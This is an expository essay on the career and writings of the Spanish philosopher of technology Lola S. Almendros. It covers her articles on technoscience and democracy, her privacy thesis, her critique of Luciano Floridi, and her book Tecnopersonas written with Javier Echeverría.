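# Lola S. Almendros: the career and writings of a Spanish philosopher of technology

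## Who Lola S. Almendros is, and her first articles on science and democracy

Lola S. Almendros, whose full name is María Dolores Sánchez Almendros, is a Spanish philosopher of technology who studies how digital technology changes people, politics and privacy. Her best-known work is *Tecnopersonas. Cómo las tecnologías nos transforman* ("Technopersons: how technologies transform us"), a 2020 book about people whose identity and actions take shape through digital technology. She wrote it with Javier Echeverría, an older philosopher whose ideas inform much of her work. Her first articles, from 2015 and 2016, were about who should decide what scientific research is for and which of its risks a society will accept.

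She signed the first of those articles with her full name and the second as Lola S. Almendros, the form she has kept. Lola is short for María Dolores. The second article quotes a sentence from the first and lists that article as her own work, which confirms that both names belong to the same author.

### Training and first posts

Almendros has a first degree in philosophy from the Complutense University of Madrid and a master's degree in "Philosophy, Science and Values" from the University of the Basque Country and the National Autonomous University of Mexico, according to *WebinarsLANAU* (2020), Red Española de Filosofía's announcement of an online event to present *Tecnopersonas*. The author note to *Ontología y epistemología de la infoesfera*, a book chapter by Almendros and Echeverría (2019), lists the same master's degree. Neither source gives dates for the degrees.

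Her early bylines fit this account. In 2015 she listed the Complutense as her only affiliation. In 2016 she listed the Complutense and the University of the Basque Country, and said she held an FPU grant at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The FPU is a Spanish state grant for doctoral students training to teach at university. An undated Vernon Press page, *Lola S. Almendros*, describes her as a doctoral researcher in the institute's department of science, technology and society, and highlights the two early articles. She then received her doctorate in logic and philosophy of science, and the author note to Almendros (2025), *Tecnoadolescentes*, describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Salamanca.

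The department shares its name with her field, science, technology and society studies (STS, or CTS in Spanish), which examines science and technology as social activities with their own values and political effects. Echeverría (2010), in *De la filosofía de la ciencia a la filosofía de la tecnociencia*, traced the field to the late 1960s, when American philosophers such as Carl Mitcham and Paul Durbin led a critical response to "Big Science", the vast and often military research programmes that began in the 1940s. By his account, the field was widespread in Spain and Latin America from the early 1980s, and by 2010 most philosophers of science writing in Spanish leaned towards it.

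Almendros nevertheless found working in STS awkward. In *¿Qué hacen las/os jóvenes filósofas/os ahora?*, a collective article she wrote with Francisco Blanco Brotons, Concha Roldán and others after a round table in November 2017, she remarked that it usually meant being too much of a sociologist for the philosophers and too much of a philosopher for the sociologists. She considered this lucky because it made her a nuisance. She and Blanco Brotons were then running the institute's international seminar for young researchers.

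### Javier Echeverría and technoscience

Echeverría trained in mathematics and philosophy. He has a doctorate in philosophy from the Complutense and a French state doctorate from the Sorbonne. According to the biographical note in Echeverría Ezponda (2018), *Valores y era digital*, he held the chair of logic and philosophy of science at the University of the Basque Country from 1986 to 1996, moved to the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy in 1996, and became a research professor at Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, in 2008.

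His *Los señores del aire: Telépolis y el tercer entorno* ("The lords of the air: Telepolis and the third environment") won Spain's national essay prize in 2000. The subtitle refers to a scheme of three environments for human life. The first is natural, the second is urban, and the third is the space that digital networks create, where people deal with one another without sharing a place.

Echeverría's other relevant idea is technoscience, meaning research that fuses science and technology, depends on computers and heavy funding, and aims at innovation. He took the word from the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour, who tended to think that technoscience had absorbed all of science. Echeverría used it more narrowly. He held that science survives wherever the search for knowledge still comes first, as in much basic research. In technoscience, knowledge is a means to commercial,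 military or political ends, and scientists work for the companies and agencies that set the priorities. He saw this change in the language of policymakers, who from the 1980s began to write "R&D&i" instead of "R&D". The "i" stood for innovation, which became the purpose of research and development.

Almendros began from the idea that if research is a way of changing the world, a philosophy that looks only at whether theories are true leaves out most of what matters about it. Philosophy must also ask which values guide research and whose they are. In 2015 she cited Echeverría for the claim that many kinds of value, including economic ones, enter into every stage of research, so none of it is neutral.

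She did not follow Echeverría in everything. She wrote "(tecno)ciencia" and never drew his distinction between technoscience and the science that continues alongside it. Echeverría also considered the militarised Big Science of the 1940s the first phase of technoscience, whereas Almendros held that technoscience began when Big Science ended. Little in her argument depends on the date. The missing distinction weakens it more, because much of what she says about commercial pressure fits a drug company's laboratory far better than a department of astronomy.

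### Information and knowledge

Sánchez Almendros (2015) challenged the belief that spending on research leads directly to progress. Her six-page article, *De la sociedad de la información a la sociedad del conocimiento*, appeared in the April–June issue of the Venezuelan journal *Utopía y Praxis Latinoamericana* and discussed how an information society could become a knowledge society. She argued that people trust science to regulate itself, much as they trust a free market to do so, and that in both cases they leave out what society wants. A system may correct its own errors well and still pursue aims that nobody outside it would have chosen.

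In an information society, as she uses the term, information flows everywhere and society depends on the products of research. Its members consume those products and bear the risks, but play no part in producing either. She called such a culture "(tecno)cientificada", roughly "technoscientised", because research has shaped it from outside. In a knowledge society, the culture would itself be technoscientific. People could understand and question research as an ordinary part of life, and everyone would share authority over it.

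More information does not turn the first kind of society into the second. Almendros rejected the familiar idea that the public lacks scientific literacy and that teaching would fix this by helping people understand what experts have decided. She wanted people to decide for themselves, and near the end of the article she argued that citizens have a right to settle which possibilities science should offer them, not just to choose among the ones it happens to offer.

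Procedures for that purpose already existed. She named consensus panels, thematic groups, referendums and Denmark's consensus conferences, in which lay citizens question experts and report their conclusions. She wrote that all of these except referendums draw few people, that what the participants agree on does not always determine the decision, and that the procedures have taken hold only in countries with a strong democratic tradition.

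Her explanation starts with uncertainty, which grows with knowledge. More things might go wrong that nobody can predict, so governments turn to experts for help. The experts can then easily move from advising on decisions to making them. When something fails, nobody can say who was responsible, a condition that the German sociologist Ulrich Beck called "organised irresponsibility". Citizens struggle to object because schools and research serve instrumental ends, private investors fund a growing share of research, and patents restrict access to much of what it produces. The public therefore lacks the means to judge, and public consultations have little effect. She treated both as parts of a single problem that is political and epistemic (to do with knowledge).

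The explanation is plausible, but she gave little evidence for it. The list of procedures comes from a 2002 chapter by the STS scholar Eduard Aibar, and she did not trace what happened to the conclusions of any consensus conference.

### The place of experts in a democracy

Almendros (2016) developed the same argument in *Tecnociencia y democracia* ("Technoscience and democracy"), a twenty-page article in issue 22 of the Spanish journal *Dilemata*. The main addition is an explanation of why science feels foreign to the people who live with it.

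For this she borrowed a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The "manifest image" is the world as people ordinarily experience and describe it; the "scientific image" is the world as theories describe it. Common sense is a good guide to the manifest image but misleads people about the scientific one. The scientific image has more power over daily life because it can change people's material surroundings, yet few people can assimilate it. Most use devices without knowing how they work, and specialists are no better off outside their own field. Almendros attributed this estrangement to specialisation, the failure to share knowledge widely, and research agendas that overlook what people need. If she is right, the difficulty of science is only part of the problem, and better explanations would not solve the rest.

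Almendros observed that experts' own ignorance gives them more power to decide. She called this a paradox, since one might expect experts to lose authority when they do not know the answer. It happens because, when the facts are unclear, only a specialist can say what is unclear about them, and officials defer to whoever can at least describe the problem.

The political half of the article concerns what institutions do with that deference. She mainly criticised Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time, which promised society a larger role but framed its goals in terms of growth and competitiveness. Citizens had no part in drafting projects or in the final assessment of results, and seemed to count only when the research led to something they could buy. The Eurobarometer surveys measure public attitudes to science, but only after decisions have been made, and the results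 aren't binding. She thought the Danish conferences and the Swiss referendums came closer to the ideal, but found it hard to tell how well informed the participants were and what difference they made.

She used climate change as an example of the harm. Experts argued for years, she wrote, and their long technical discussion let politicians avoid responsibility and gave them an excuse to ignore the public. This is a fairly weak example, because climate scientists had agreed long before 2016 that human activity was warming the planet, and much of the delay came from governments and industries that did not like that conclusion. Her example of genetically modified crops is better, because European citizens did challenge the experts, partly because they thought safety and efficiency were not the only values at stake.

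Her solution was to rank the two kinds of authority. Experts keep their authority on questions of knowledge, but it is subordinate to what society finds desirable, since that is the source of all political legitimacy. No amount of expertise can establish how much risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement about what people are willing to live with. This is the strongest argument in the article, and it holds even if one doubts the philosophy she built around it.

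That philosophy comes from Richard Rorty and the later Wittgenstein. On this view, truth is a construction that has proved successful within a form of life, and objectivity is agreement among people competent to judge. Almendros concluded that scientific truth is as contingent as social desirability. The obvious objection is that whether a vaccine works does not depend on what anyone has agreed. She denied being a relativist, and would presumably reply that a theory has to succeed at something, and that people can debate what that should be. This reply opens the goals of research to public discussion but does not make the results a matter of agreement in the same way. Her argument for democracy does not require the results to be a matter of agreement.

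### Open movements, and whether access brings power

In both articles, she placed her hopes in what she called open movements, communities that produce and share knowledge without the usual restrictions. They are founded on free software (which anyone may inspect, change and pass on), Creative Commons licences (which let authors permit copying in advance) and open access (the free online publication of research). In 2015 she added open data, open peer review and crowdfunding. She was most interested in how their members work together, as volunteers who cooperate across borders and defend knowledge as common property.

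She expected cheaper and faster publication to let more people check and criticise results, and thought schools and universities could adopt the same habits. She also expected communities of this kind to bring the scientific image closer to ordinary citizens, who could then help construct it, and to undermine the hierarchies used to justify technocracy, or rule by experts. She called these communities a preamble to the knowledge society.

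Almendros saw that being able to read a paper does not give someone a say in what the next one will study. She wrote that making knowledge public falls well short of sharing it socially, and even further short of making it democratic. She also conceded that, despite the advantages of open access, knowledge still did not spread beyond its usual academic and expert circles. This was a noticeable retreat, because a year earlier she had presented open access as the remedy for that confinement.

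Almendros concludes that access alone does not give citizens power over decisions. They would also need different schooling, looser rules on patents and intellectual property, and binding public deliberation on the aims, regulation and evaluation of research.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and Almendros left it largely open. Deliberation binds only when a parliament, a ministry or a funding body accepts its results, yet she wrote that this sort of change could not be expected from traditional institutions. She looked to the open movements to start it, but she did not explain how a community of volunteers would come to bind a ministry, and she described no case in either article where such a community altered a research programme or a regulation. She also objected that experts cannot speak for what society wants, but volunteers with the time and skill to join an open project are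 self-selected, and it is not clear that they can speak for it either.

She also admitted an obstacle that no licence removes, which is that as knowledge grows, each person, expert or not, can grasp a smaller share of it. Her ideal was a society in which every citizen is practised in all the culture's "language games", Wittgenstein's term for ways of using words that belong to particular activities. By her own account of specialisation, that ideal becomes harder to reach as knowledge grows.

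## Doctoral research on privacy, and the critique of Luciano Floridi

By November 2017 Almendros had turned from the public control of research to the companies that run social networks. Almendros and colleagues reported that, at that month's round table of young philosophers, she said she had come to philosophy through STS, especially through the question of privacy on those networks. She already had a degree in philosophy, so she presumably meant that this was how she found her subject.

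She wrote that she had been stopped by a puzzle about how companies made money from running social networks, which looked to her like enormous, interactive, international photograph albums. Marketing and advertising seemed to be only part of the answer. She wanted to know how companies profited from personal data, what kind of power this gave them, and how it affected people's idea of intimacy. She had complained that citizens consume the products of scientific research and bear its risks without any say in it. They have no more say on a social network, where they also supply what the company sells.

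### The doctoral years and the thesis

She worked on these questions as a doctoral researcher in the CSIC's department of science, technology and society. *Tecno-Estados, infoesfera y tecnopolítica* (Echeverría and Almendros, 2020) described her research as covering the political and social consequences of the "ideology of transparency", the legal and privacy problems of social networks, and the possibilities for democratic and feminist practice in digital spaces. In 2017 she had written that the rule of transparency conceals how opaque the means of subjection are. Companies learn a great deal about their users but disclose very little about themselves.

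Her interest in feminism also led her to co-edit the 2019 book *Knowledges, Practices and Activism from Feminist Epistemologies* with Eulalia Pérez Sedeño and two other scholars. According to Vernon Press' *Eulalia Pérez Sedeño*, Pérez Sedeño is a professor at the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy who works on science, technology and gender, and coordinates a network of more than 100 researchers in ten countries.

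Almendros received her doctorate from the University of Salamanca on 11 November 2021 with the thesis *El problema de la privacidad en el giro informacional* ("The problem of privacy in the informational turn"). According to its subtitle, the thesis analysed techno-political processes of subjectivation. Subjectivation, a term associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is the process by which people become subjects of a particular kind. The thesis won an extraordinary doctoral prize, which Spanish universities give to a few of their best theses. It also qualified as an international doctorate, which under Spanish rules requires at least three months of research abroad.

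Almendros's supervisor was almost certainly Pérez Sedeño. The CSIC list that includes the thesis does not name a supervisor, but it contains all fourteen theses credited to Pérez Sedeño as supervisor in CSIC's *Publicaciones y dirección de tesis de Eulalia Pérez Sedeño* (2023), where the record of supervision ends in 2017. Almendros may also have had a second supervisor.

Almendros described her plan for the research four years before she finished it. She would begin with the law and the gap between the civil rights defined in Europe and the commercial contract people accept when they join a platform run from across the Atlantic. She called this the easy part, because the rights at least have clear definitions. She would then use surveys by Eurostat and FECYT, Spain's science and technology foundation, to study how people see technology, and ask how social relations change when people who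 talk to one another become producers and consumers of information. Finally, she would ask whether social movements that organise online are free and whether they achieve anything. She considered privacy on social networks and freedom to be the same problem.

### Floridi's informational world

To explain what had changed, she and Echeverría drew on Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who holds that digital technology has altered reality itself as well as the way people live. In *Ingenierías, sociedades digitales e infoesfera*, Almendros and Echeverría (2019) recommended his work to engineers and criticised it fairly gently. They criticised it much more harshly in *Tecno-Estados*, an article they submitted in June 2019, the month the gentler one appeared. The difference therefore probably owes more to their intended readers than to a change of opinion.

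Floridi called the present change the fourth revolution in how humans see themselves. Copernicus moved them from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed them among the animals, and Freud showed that they do not fully know their own minds. Floridi credited the fourth to Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, because after Turing humans were no longer the only beings that process information.

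Floridi uses three terms to describe the result. The "infosphere" is the whole environment of informational entities, with their properties and relations. It is wider than cyberspace because it also includes analogue and offline things, such as paper letters. An "inforg" is an informational organism that lives there among other agents, natural and artificial. Nobody needs an implant to become one, so an inforg is not a cyborg. "Onlife" is life in which people can no longer separate their online and offline activities.

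Almendros and Echeverría accepted that these words describe something real, which they dated to what they called the informational turn. An earlier computational turn had brought digital devices into people's lives but left most practices recognisable, and people could still tell when they were online. The informational turn is economic and social more than technical. Companies learned to extract value from the content of people's lives as well as from the quantity of data, and information began to organise work, friendship and politics. In 2020 Echeverría and Almendros described the infosphere as a realm of clouds that had grown out of Echeverría's third environment, the space of digital networks.

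### Whether reality is information

Floridi went further and held that reality has an informational structure. His method depends on "levels of abstraction", the sets of features that someone chooses to observe for a given purpose. A librarian might describe a library by its loans and an architect by its walls, but neither describes the library as it is in itself. Floridi used this method to argue against people who think the universe is literally a digital computer. He held that "digital" and "analogue" are ways of presenting reality at a certain level of abstraction, so neither term describes what reality ultimately is.

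Almendros and Echeverría applied this argument to Floridi's own view. If being able to model the world digitally does not make it digital, being able to model it as information does not make it informational. They concluded that his claims are really about knowledge, and that treating them this way could resolve the difficulty in his ontology, his account of what exists. They also had a practical reason for preferring this reading. If technology changes reality, which then forces people to change their practices, nobody can choose otherwise, whereas if the practices come first, the people who build and use the technology can still alter it.

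In 2020 they raised three objections:

- If everything is information, information can be anything, and the word explains little.
- The world may operate through information without consisting of it.
- People now use computers to build their knowledge of reality, but that does not make reality information.

The objections about how the world operates and how people come to know it are sound, and they show that Floridi's conclusion does not follow from the spread of computers, though he might have other grounds for it. The complaint that the word "information" explains little is weaker. Physicists also make a claim about everything, that it consists of particles and fields, and their claim is useful because they can describe in detail how particles and fields behave. Floridi was also more cautious than the phrase "everything is information" suggests. He described his position as a minimal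 commitment about what exists, limited to the structure of reality.

Echeverría and Almendros stressed that information is in everything, whether or not everything is information. People live as inforgs because they must operate through information to work or keep in touch. They therefore called the inforg a construct rather than a discovery. If living this way were part of human nature, nothing could be done about it, but an arrangement that somebody built and somebody profits from can be challenged politically.

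### The charge of neutrality

They mainly accused Floridi of making the infosphere look neutral. They argued that his map of it includes no interests, so conflicts seem to arise only from what individual agents do, and that he overlooks the conditions that determine who can act and how far. They inferred this neutrality from what they thought he had left out, and did not quote him asserting it.

Part of this critique conflicts with Floridi's own writing. In *Ética de la información*, he argued that informational objects can matter morally beyond their usefulness, and can help to establish duties and legally enforceable rights. An environment where every object may have a moral claim is hardly free of values. He also judged actions by the order or disorder they cause in the infosphere, which gives an action moral weight regardless of the agent's intent.

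Almendros and Echeverría had themselves given more evidence in Floridi's favour in their 2019 chapter on the infosphere. They explained his idea of "infraethics", the background of expectations and practices, such as trust, privacy and fair competition, that makes good conduct easier. Infraethics concerns the conditions in which people act, which they accused him of neglecting. They also reported that he saw big data as an ethical problem involving the companies that add value to it, including Amazon, Facebook and Google.

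Floridi's later work also suggests that he does not think the environment is neutral between people's purposes. Lopez (2025), in *Ética de la inteligencia artificial de Luciano Floridi*, identified "enveloping" as one of his key concepts and connected his work with the worry that people are turning the world, and themselves, into an environment that suits intelligent machines.

A narrower version of the criticism holds. Floridi's ethics gives moral worth to every entity, but that cannot show which entities have power over others. It also lists conditions for good conduct without explaining who gains when those conditions fail. Echeverría and Almendros wanted an account of ownership, which Floridi's ethics does not provide.

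However, their account of who loses out is inconsistent. They observed that becoming an inforg requires devices, which cost money, that only some humans are inforgs, and that artificial agents have owners. On the same page, they called the loss of freedom "absolutely democratic" because it affects everyone, and wrote that talk of inequality was starting to lose its meaning. If access depends on money and a few companies own the system, inequality is central to their case.

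### Automatic things and autonomous people

Echeverría and Almendros also argued that people confuse automatism with autonomy. A thermostat is automatic because it runs without anyone attending to it, whereas an autonomous person can ask whether the room should be warm. They did not define the terms this precisely, but their argument depends on a distinction like this.

They described the confusion as happening in two steps. People first see devices acting without help and begin to treat them as agents with a will of their own. They then take the device as their model of action and come to think of human behaviour as automatic too. The damage is hard to notice because the connected system works so well.

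They saw this confusion in Floridi's definition of inforgs, in which humans share the infosphere with artificial agents that process information "logically and autonomously". In their view, this autonomy is just automatism. But Floridi did distinguish between the two kinds of agent. In a passage that Almendros and Echeverría quoted in 2019, he wrote that artificial moral agents are accountable but not necessarily responsible. He could therefore say that a machine had caused a wrong without blaming it.

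The distinction is still useful, because it separates how well a system runs from who sets its purposes. A platform may let people do more and more while leaving them less able to decide the purpose of what they do. The psychological claim is weaker, because Echeverría and Almendros cited no study showing that people who treat devices as agents come to think of themselves as machines. Someone could shout at a printer, for example, without drawing any conclusion about human freedom.

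### How platforms make money from social life

They explain the puzzle of the photograph album by arguing that the album is also used to study its customers. A platform company observes people before working out what to sell them, whereas an older kind of business made something and then looked for buyers. Friendship and conversation become a source of economic value once the company records them as information.

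They gave four reasons why this became possible. Governments did not regulate the financial and informational economy as it grew. A market emerged in which information was both a commodity and a form of capital. Companies found ways to draw economic value from what was socially or politically valuable. The distinction between public and private also became less clear, because private firms took over public services and individuals published details of their private lives.

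Echeverría and Almendros called the owners of these platforms the "lords of the clouds". People keep their identities on the platforms and are busier than ever there, but on contractual terms that the owners set. Echeverría and Almendros argued that the owners' economic gain is a political loss for everyone else, because each disclosure makes a person easier to manipulate. They thought this power was hard to see because nobody orders people to post, and people feel free when they do.

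This explains the business better than her early remarks did, and it connects privacy with politics. The step from advertising to a loss of freedom needs more support than they gave it. They called the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, the tip of the iceberg, but they did not show that its advertisements had changed anyone's vote. They could have made a better argument, that if a company can study people closely and they cannot study it in return, they depend on its restraint and have lost some freedom even if it never manipulates them.

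### What states can still do

Echeverría and Almendros used "technopolitics" for political action that people cannot carry out without information technology. Their examples ranged from managing public debt to election campaigns. They concluded that states had lost most of their power in this setting. They argued that states regulate by predicting what will happen, and that regulators cannot keep up with innovation because it is uncertain by nature. They cited the failure of the United Nations summits on the information society in 2003 and 2005, and added that large unions of states had done no better.

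The European Union was already a difficult case when they submitted the article. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which lets authorities fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, had applied since May 2018. They did not discuss the regulation, which is surprising because Almendros had planned to begin her thesis with European rights and American platforms.

Later EU law makes their claim harder to defend, because it regulates the process that, in their account, turns social life into economic value. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms may not use profiling to aim advertisements at children, and the largest ones must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Digital Markets Act of the same year limits how the biggest companies combine personal data from different services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €200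 million under this act for making users either pay or accept personalised advertising.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). These powers are weaker evidence on the point in dispute, because they apply to the makers of models and not to the trade in personal data. They do show that a union of states can claim authority over a technology that was barely on the market when Echeverría and Almendros wrote.

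Their argument from uncertainty also fails because regulators do not have to predict every product. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services each year, which shifts part of the prediction to the companies. They can still argue that regulation has had a limited effect. The fine on Meta was well under 1% of its revenue for the previous year, and selling advertisements based on personal data is still its main business. European states can regulate platforms, but they have not yet changed who owns them or how most of them make money.

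### Resistance and anonymity

Echeverría and Almendros thought most online activism addressed the wrong opponent, because they believed that states had lost their power. Activists petition governments on platforms that profit from the traffic. A platform helps them organise and be seen, but it also turns their complaints into noise or fashion, and may censor the criticism that would threaten it. Echeverría and Almendros examined no particular campaign, so this is more a hypothesis about why movements fail than a finding that they do. If the EU can regulate platforms after all, activists who lobby for stricter rules are not wasting their time.

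The authors asked how a "symbiont", someone who lives in this close dependence on the infosphere, could become free. They set out four conditions. People would have to understand their situation as symbionts, what keeps them in it, and the logic by which it works, and they would have to be able to act against that logic. Understanding requires research on the information economy, marketing, and why people willingly take part. Action requires technical knowledge guided by different values. This is what the authors meant by saying that resistance must take the form of hacktivism, political action by people with a hacker's skills. They discussed hacktivism as political theory and did not describe any operation.

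They placed most weight on anonymity. If power comes from knowing who people are and what they do, those who resist it have to be hard to identify. The article ends by calling anonymity the political condition for exercising freedom onlife. On this view, privacy is more than a personal preference for being left alone, because people need it to act together without being watched by the companies they oppose.

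This was a considerable change for Almendros. In 2015 and 2016 she had put her hopes in open movements that published their knowledge for anyone to use. Now she and Echeverría contrasted encrypted sharing with open sharing, arguing that platforms had turned openness to their own advantage. The two positions are compatible if institutions should be open and individuals should be able to hide, but she and Echeverría did not make that distinction.

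In her early work, Almendros had also objected to experts who make decisions for which nobody can hold them responsible. An anonymous group is even harder to hold responsible, and the people on whose behalf it attacks a platform cannot question its aims or vote it out. Echeverría and Almendros wrote that technopolitics ought to be democratic even though it could not be parliamentary, but they did not say how citizens would have any control over collectives whose members and actions must both remain unknown.

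## Tecnopersonas, the book with Javier Echeverría

Echeverría and Almendros thought the lords of the clouds were powerful because these companies owned the platforms where people spend much of their lives. In *Tecnopersonas. Cómo las tecnologías nos transforman*, a 454-page book published by Trea in 2020, they argued that the companies also own their users' digital identities, which they build from the data people leave whenever they pay, write or look something up through a computer system. Echeverría and Almendros called these identities technopersons, and later in the book extended the word to robots and fictional characters.

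### The idea before the collaboration

Echeverría was using the word *tecnopersona* before he and Almendros wrote together. Ambrosini (2023), in *Javier Echeverría's Perspective*, traced the idea to a lecture Echeverría gave in Argentina in May 2016, which he later published with "Tecno-mundos y tecno-personas" in its title. He set the idea out more fully in a conference paper, *Tecnociencias e innovaciones* (Echeverría Ezponda, 2017), where he proposed making *tecno-* an ordinary Spanish prefix and gave the technoperson as his main example.

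He described two ways to make a technoperson. One is to give an existing person technology that extends what they can perceive, remember and communicate. The other is to give machines humanlike abilities, which he left aside as a matter for artificial intelligence.

He also matched a kind of person to each of his three environments. People have bodies in the natural environment and are citizens in the urban one, with names and passport numbers that a state recognises. In the third environment they are technopersons, with usernames, passwords and card numbers issued by companies. Most people have several of these identities, so there are more technopersons than people. He thought what technopersons do matters more than what they are, and that they have no awareness of themselves. Other people can operate them remotely.

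Echeverría called this last condition "hetero-awareness" in *Digital Technopeople* (2018), a short article in English published by BBVA OpenMind. His example was the zombie computer, a machine that carries out a stranger's orders without its owner noticing. He added that a technoperson includes whatever others do with its data, as well as what it does itself.

There seems to be no public account of how Echeverría and Almendros came to write together, but she had studied and done research at institutions where he had worked, and had cited him since 2015. In its announcement, Red Española de Filosofía described the book as "escrito al alimón" (written jointly), and no source shows who wrote which chapter.

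Their earlier work suggests where some of the book's material came from. The chapters on the three environments and the lords of the clouds develop Echeverría's ideas. A later part, on why an information society fails to become a knowledge society, returns to the subject of Almendros's first article, and its discussion of transparency matches her doctoral research. These links only suggest where the ideas began, so the book's claims belong to both authors.

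Almendros and Echeverría presented the book online on 17 June 2020. Antonio Ariño, the vice-rector for culture at the University of Valencia, introduced them, and Adolfo Plasencia moderated the debate.

### Masks, techniques and technosciences

The book has three parts. The first covers the history of the idea of a person and the history of technology. The second develops the idea of the technoperson, and the third consists of five "conceptual experiments", in which the authors work out the consequences of a hypothesis without collecting data. An appendix discusses Covid-19.

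Echeverría and Almendros begin with the old meaning of "person", a mask. In the ancient world, to be a person was to play a role that others recognised, often one with legal and economic standing. Modern philosophers from Descartes to Kant made self-consciousness and moral responsibility central. Technopersons have the mask and the economic role but not the self-consciousness. *Configuraciones tecnocientíficas en la construcción de sujetos* (Sánchez Arrieta, 2025) quotes a passage in which they wrote that people already use their voices and bodies as masks every day, and know how to change them. Online profiles are therefore less new than they seem. The main difference is that a company keeps the profile, while people can take off their other masks themselves.

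The history of technology runs from techniques to technologies and then to technosciences. Techniques are ways of doing things, such as speaking, dancing or farming, and are much older than science. Technologies came with industry, which valued machines for their efficiency and profit. Technosciences, the subject of Echeverría's earlier work, depend on marketing as well as research. Echeverría (2024) restated this distinction in *Tecnodiversidad* and cited *Tecnopersonas* for it.

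Writing a letter by hand, for example, is a technique, and typing it on a factory-made machine uses an industrial technology. Sending it by email depends on technoscience, because email relies on software and servers that a company runs and can change at any time. The older skills remain necessary, since anyone who uses a phone must still know how to write, even if only with their thumbs, as Echeverría remarked. But at each stage the writer controls less of what the letter depends on.

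### The three types of technoperson

Di Gregori (2024), in *Crítica bibliográfica de Tecnopersonas*, reported the book's general definition. Technopersons are natural or legal persons whose identity, functions and interactions computerised systems shape or partly constitute. (A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as able to own property and make contracts.) The authors then distinguished three types:

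- **People, organisations and patented life.** This type covers what natural and legal persons do through computer systems. It also includes living things that someone has computerised and patented.
- **Robots and software.** These simulate or extend human abilities, including mental ones.
- **Digitised characters.** They may be historical, living or fictional, and they serve as models for the other technopersons.

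The types overlap. An influencer is both a human being who acts through a platform and a character that this human being has created. Echeverría and Almendros also held that being a technoperson is a matter of degree, so someone who uses a bank card once a month is less of a technoperson than someone who works, shops and makes friends online.

Patented life is the odd member of the first type. It comes from Echeverría's distinction between a gene, which is a physical thing, and a "technogene", which is the gene's sequence in a computer. He wrote that technogenes can be patented and genes cannot. But in 2013 the United States Supreme Court distinguished between natural DNA, which nobody can patent just by isolating it, and synthetic DNA, which can qualify for a patent. Putting a gene's sequence into a computer does not by itself give anyone ownership of the gene.

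### An account that outlives its owner

Echeverría wrote in 2017 that technopersons go on existing after the person dies. A year later, in the BBVA OpenMind article, he explained that they can do so because their actions are automated. Suppose a woman who runs a small online shop dies, and the state registers her death. Her bank keeps paying her subscriptions until someone informs it. The shop's software takes orders and thanks customers in her name, and a social network reminds her friends of her birthday.

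The woman leaves at least three technopersons, one each with the bank, the shop platform and the social network. None of them reflects her death, and each falls under a different contract. Kovacic and Navarro (2021) noted the same mismatch in *Tecno-especies* when discussing Echeverría's earlier account, in which the state records a person's death but their digital traces remain.

A will also has effects after its author's death, and banks carried out standing orders long before the internet. But a will records the dead person's own decisions, whereas the shop deals with customers she never knew and the network can use her data for purposes she never chose. The word "technoperson" conveys this better than "account" does.

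The word is less helpful for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the shop takes money for goods that nobody will send, the customer has to claim from the woman's estate or from the platform, because a technoperson cannot be held liable. The companies do not have complete control either, because since December 2018 Spanish law has allowed relatives and heirs to ask a provider to give them access to a dead person's content or delete it, unless that person had forbidden this.

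### How the lords of the clouds rule

Echeverría and Almendros described the third environment as neofeudal. Google, Amazon, Facebook and similar companies each have a domain made of networks instead of land. A user enters it by clicking "Accept". Echeverría had earlier called this an act of submission, because the user must then obey rules that no parliament has voted on. The company writes the rules, judges who has broken them and can expel a user without a trial.

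The comparison is limited because a medieval serf could not legally leave the land, whereas a user can close an account, although that may mean leaving behind friends, customers and years of records. Echeverría and Almendros make a stronger objection when they criticize one company for making the law, judging and punishing, because this holds even if users are free to leave.

They also thought that the companies rule minds, drawing on the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells, who held that power depends on shaping how people think. They adapted Descartes's hypothesis of an evil genius who deceives him about everything, and applied the same doubt to what people read on screens. The hypothesis is more plausible there because a company does decide what appears.

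Two of the conceptual experiments are about the tweet. A tweet is a sentence to its author, but the software that carries it consists of commands that run without any understanding. Echeverría and Almendros concluded that users are playing a language game whose rules they do not know. They also argued that social networks redefine social life in economic terms and so cancel politics, because speech there loses much of its power to make others act.

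This goes too far. In October 2017 the hashtag #MeToo led many people to describe sexual harassment and assault, and many powerful men lost their jobs. A company profited from the traffic, but the speech still had political effects. Echeverría and Almendros could reply that such cases are rare, but a conceptual experiment cannot establish how often they occur.

The other three experiments cover time and space, truth, and political power. Almendros and Echeverría argued that everything online seems to happen at once, so people feel they must always be available. They also argued that personalised information makes people less likely to argue with those who disagree, and that opinion replaces knowledge. Commercial and political marketing, in their view, influences what people want by working on their emotions and sense of freedom. They concluded that the result is an alienated life in which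 people know less about their world and can do less to change it. Almendros also published a chapter of her own in 2020, *Tecnopersonas sujetos alienados* ("Technopersons, alienated subjects").

### What they proposed

The authors' article on technopolitics had recommended hacktivism and anonymity. In the book they relied much more on law and public institutions. Their proposals, nine of which close the seventh chapter, include:

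- extending the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to the third environment, with no discrimination by place of access or by cognitive and technological ability;
- recognising users as the owners of their data;
- creating public clouds under public management;
- separating the powers that platforms now combine, with independent courts for disputes online;
- teaching people, especially children, how the languages behind their screens work.

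Echeverría and Almendros argued that users should rebel if the companies resist, but must first understand that they are in servitude. They presented the nine measures as a basis for public debate, and warned that the third environment was "too important not to be prudent when acting". Ambrosini approved of this caution and compared it with that of the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, who feared that rebellion might replace one tyranny with another.

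Independent courts are the most promising of these ideas, because they would end a company's power to judge its own users. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since taken a step in this direction. It requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and lets users take the dispute to an independent body, although that body's decisions do not bind the platform.

Ownership of data is more doubtful. An owner can sell, and people who click "Accept" without reading the terms would probably sell their data cheaply. Much personal data also concerns several people. A message, for example, has a sender and a recipient, and it is not obvious which would own it. A right that nobody can sign away would protect users better.

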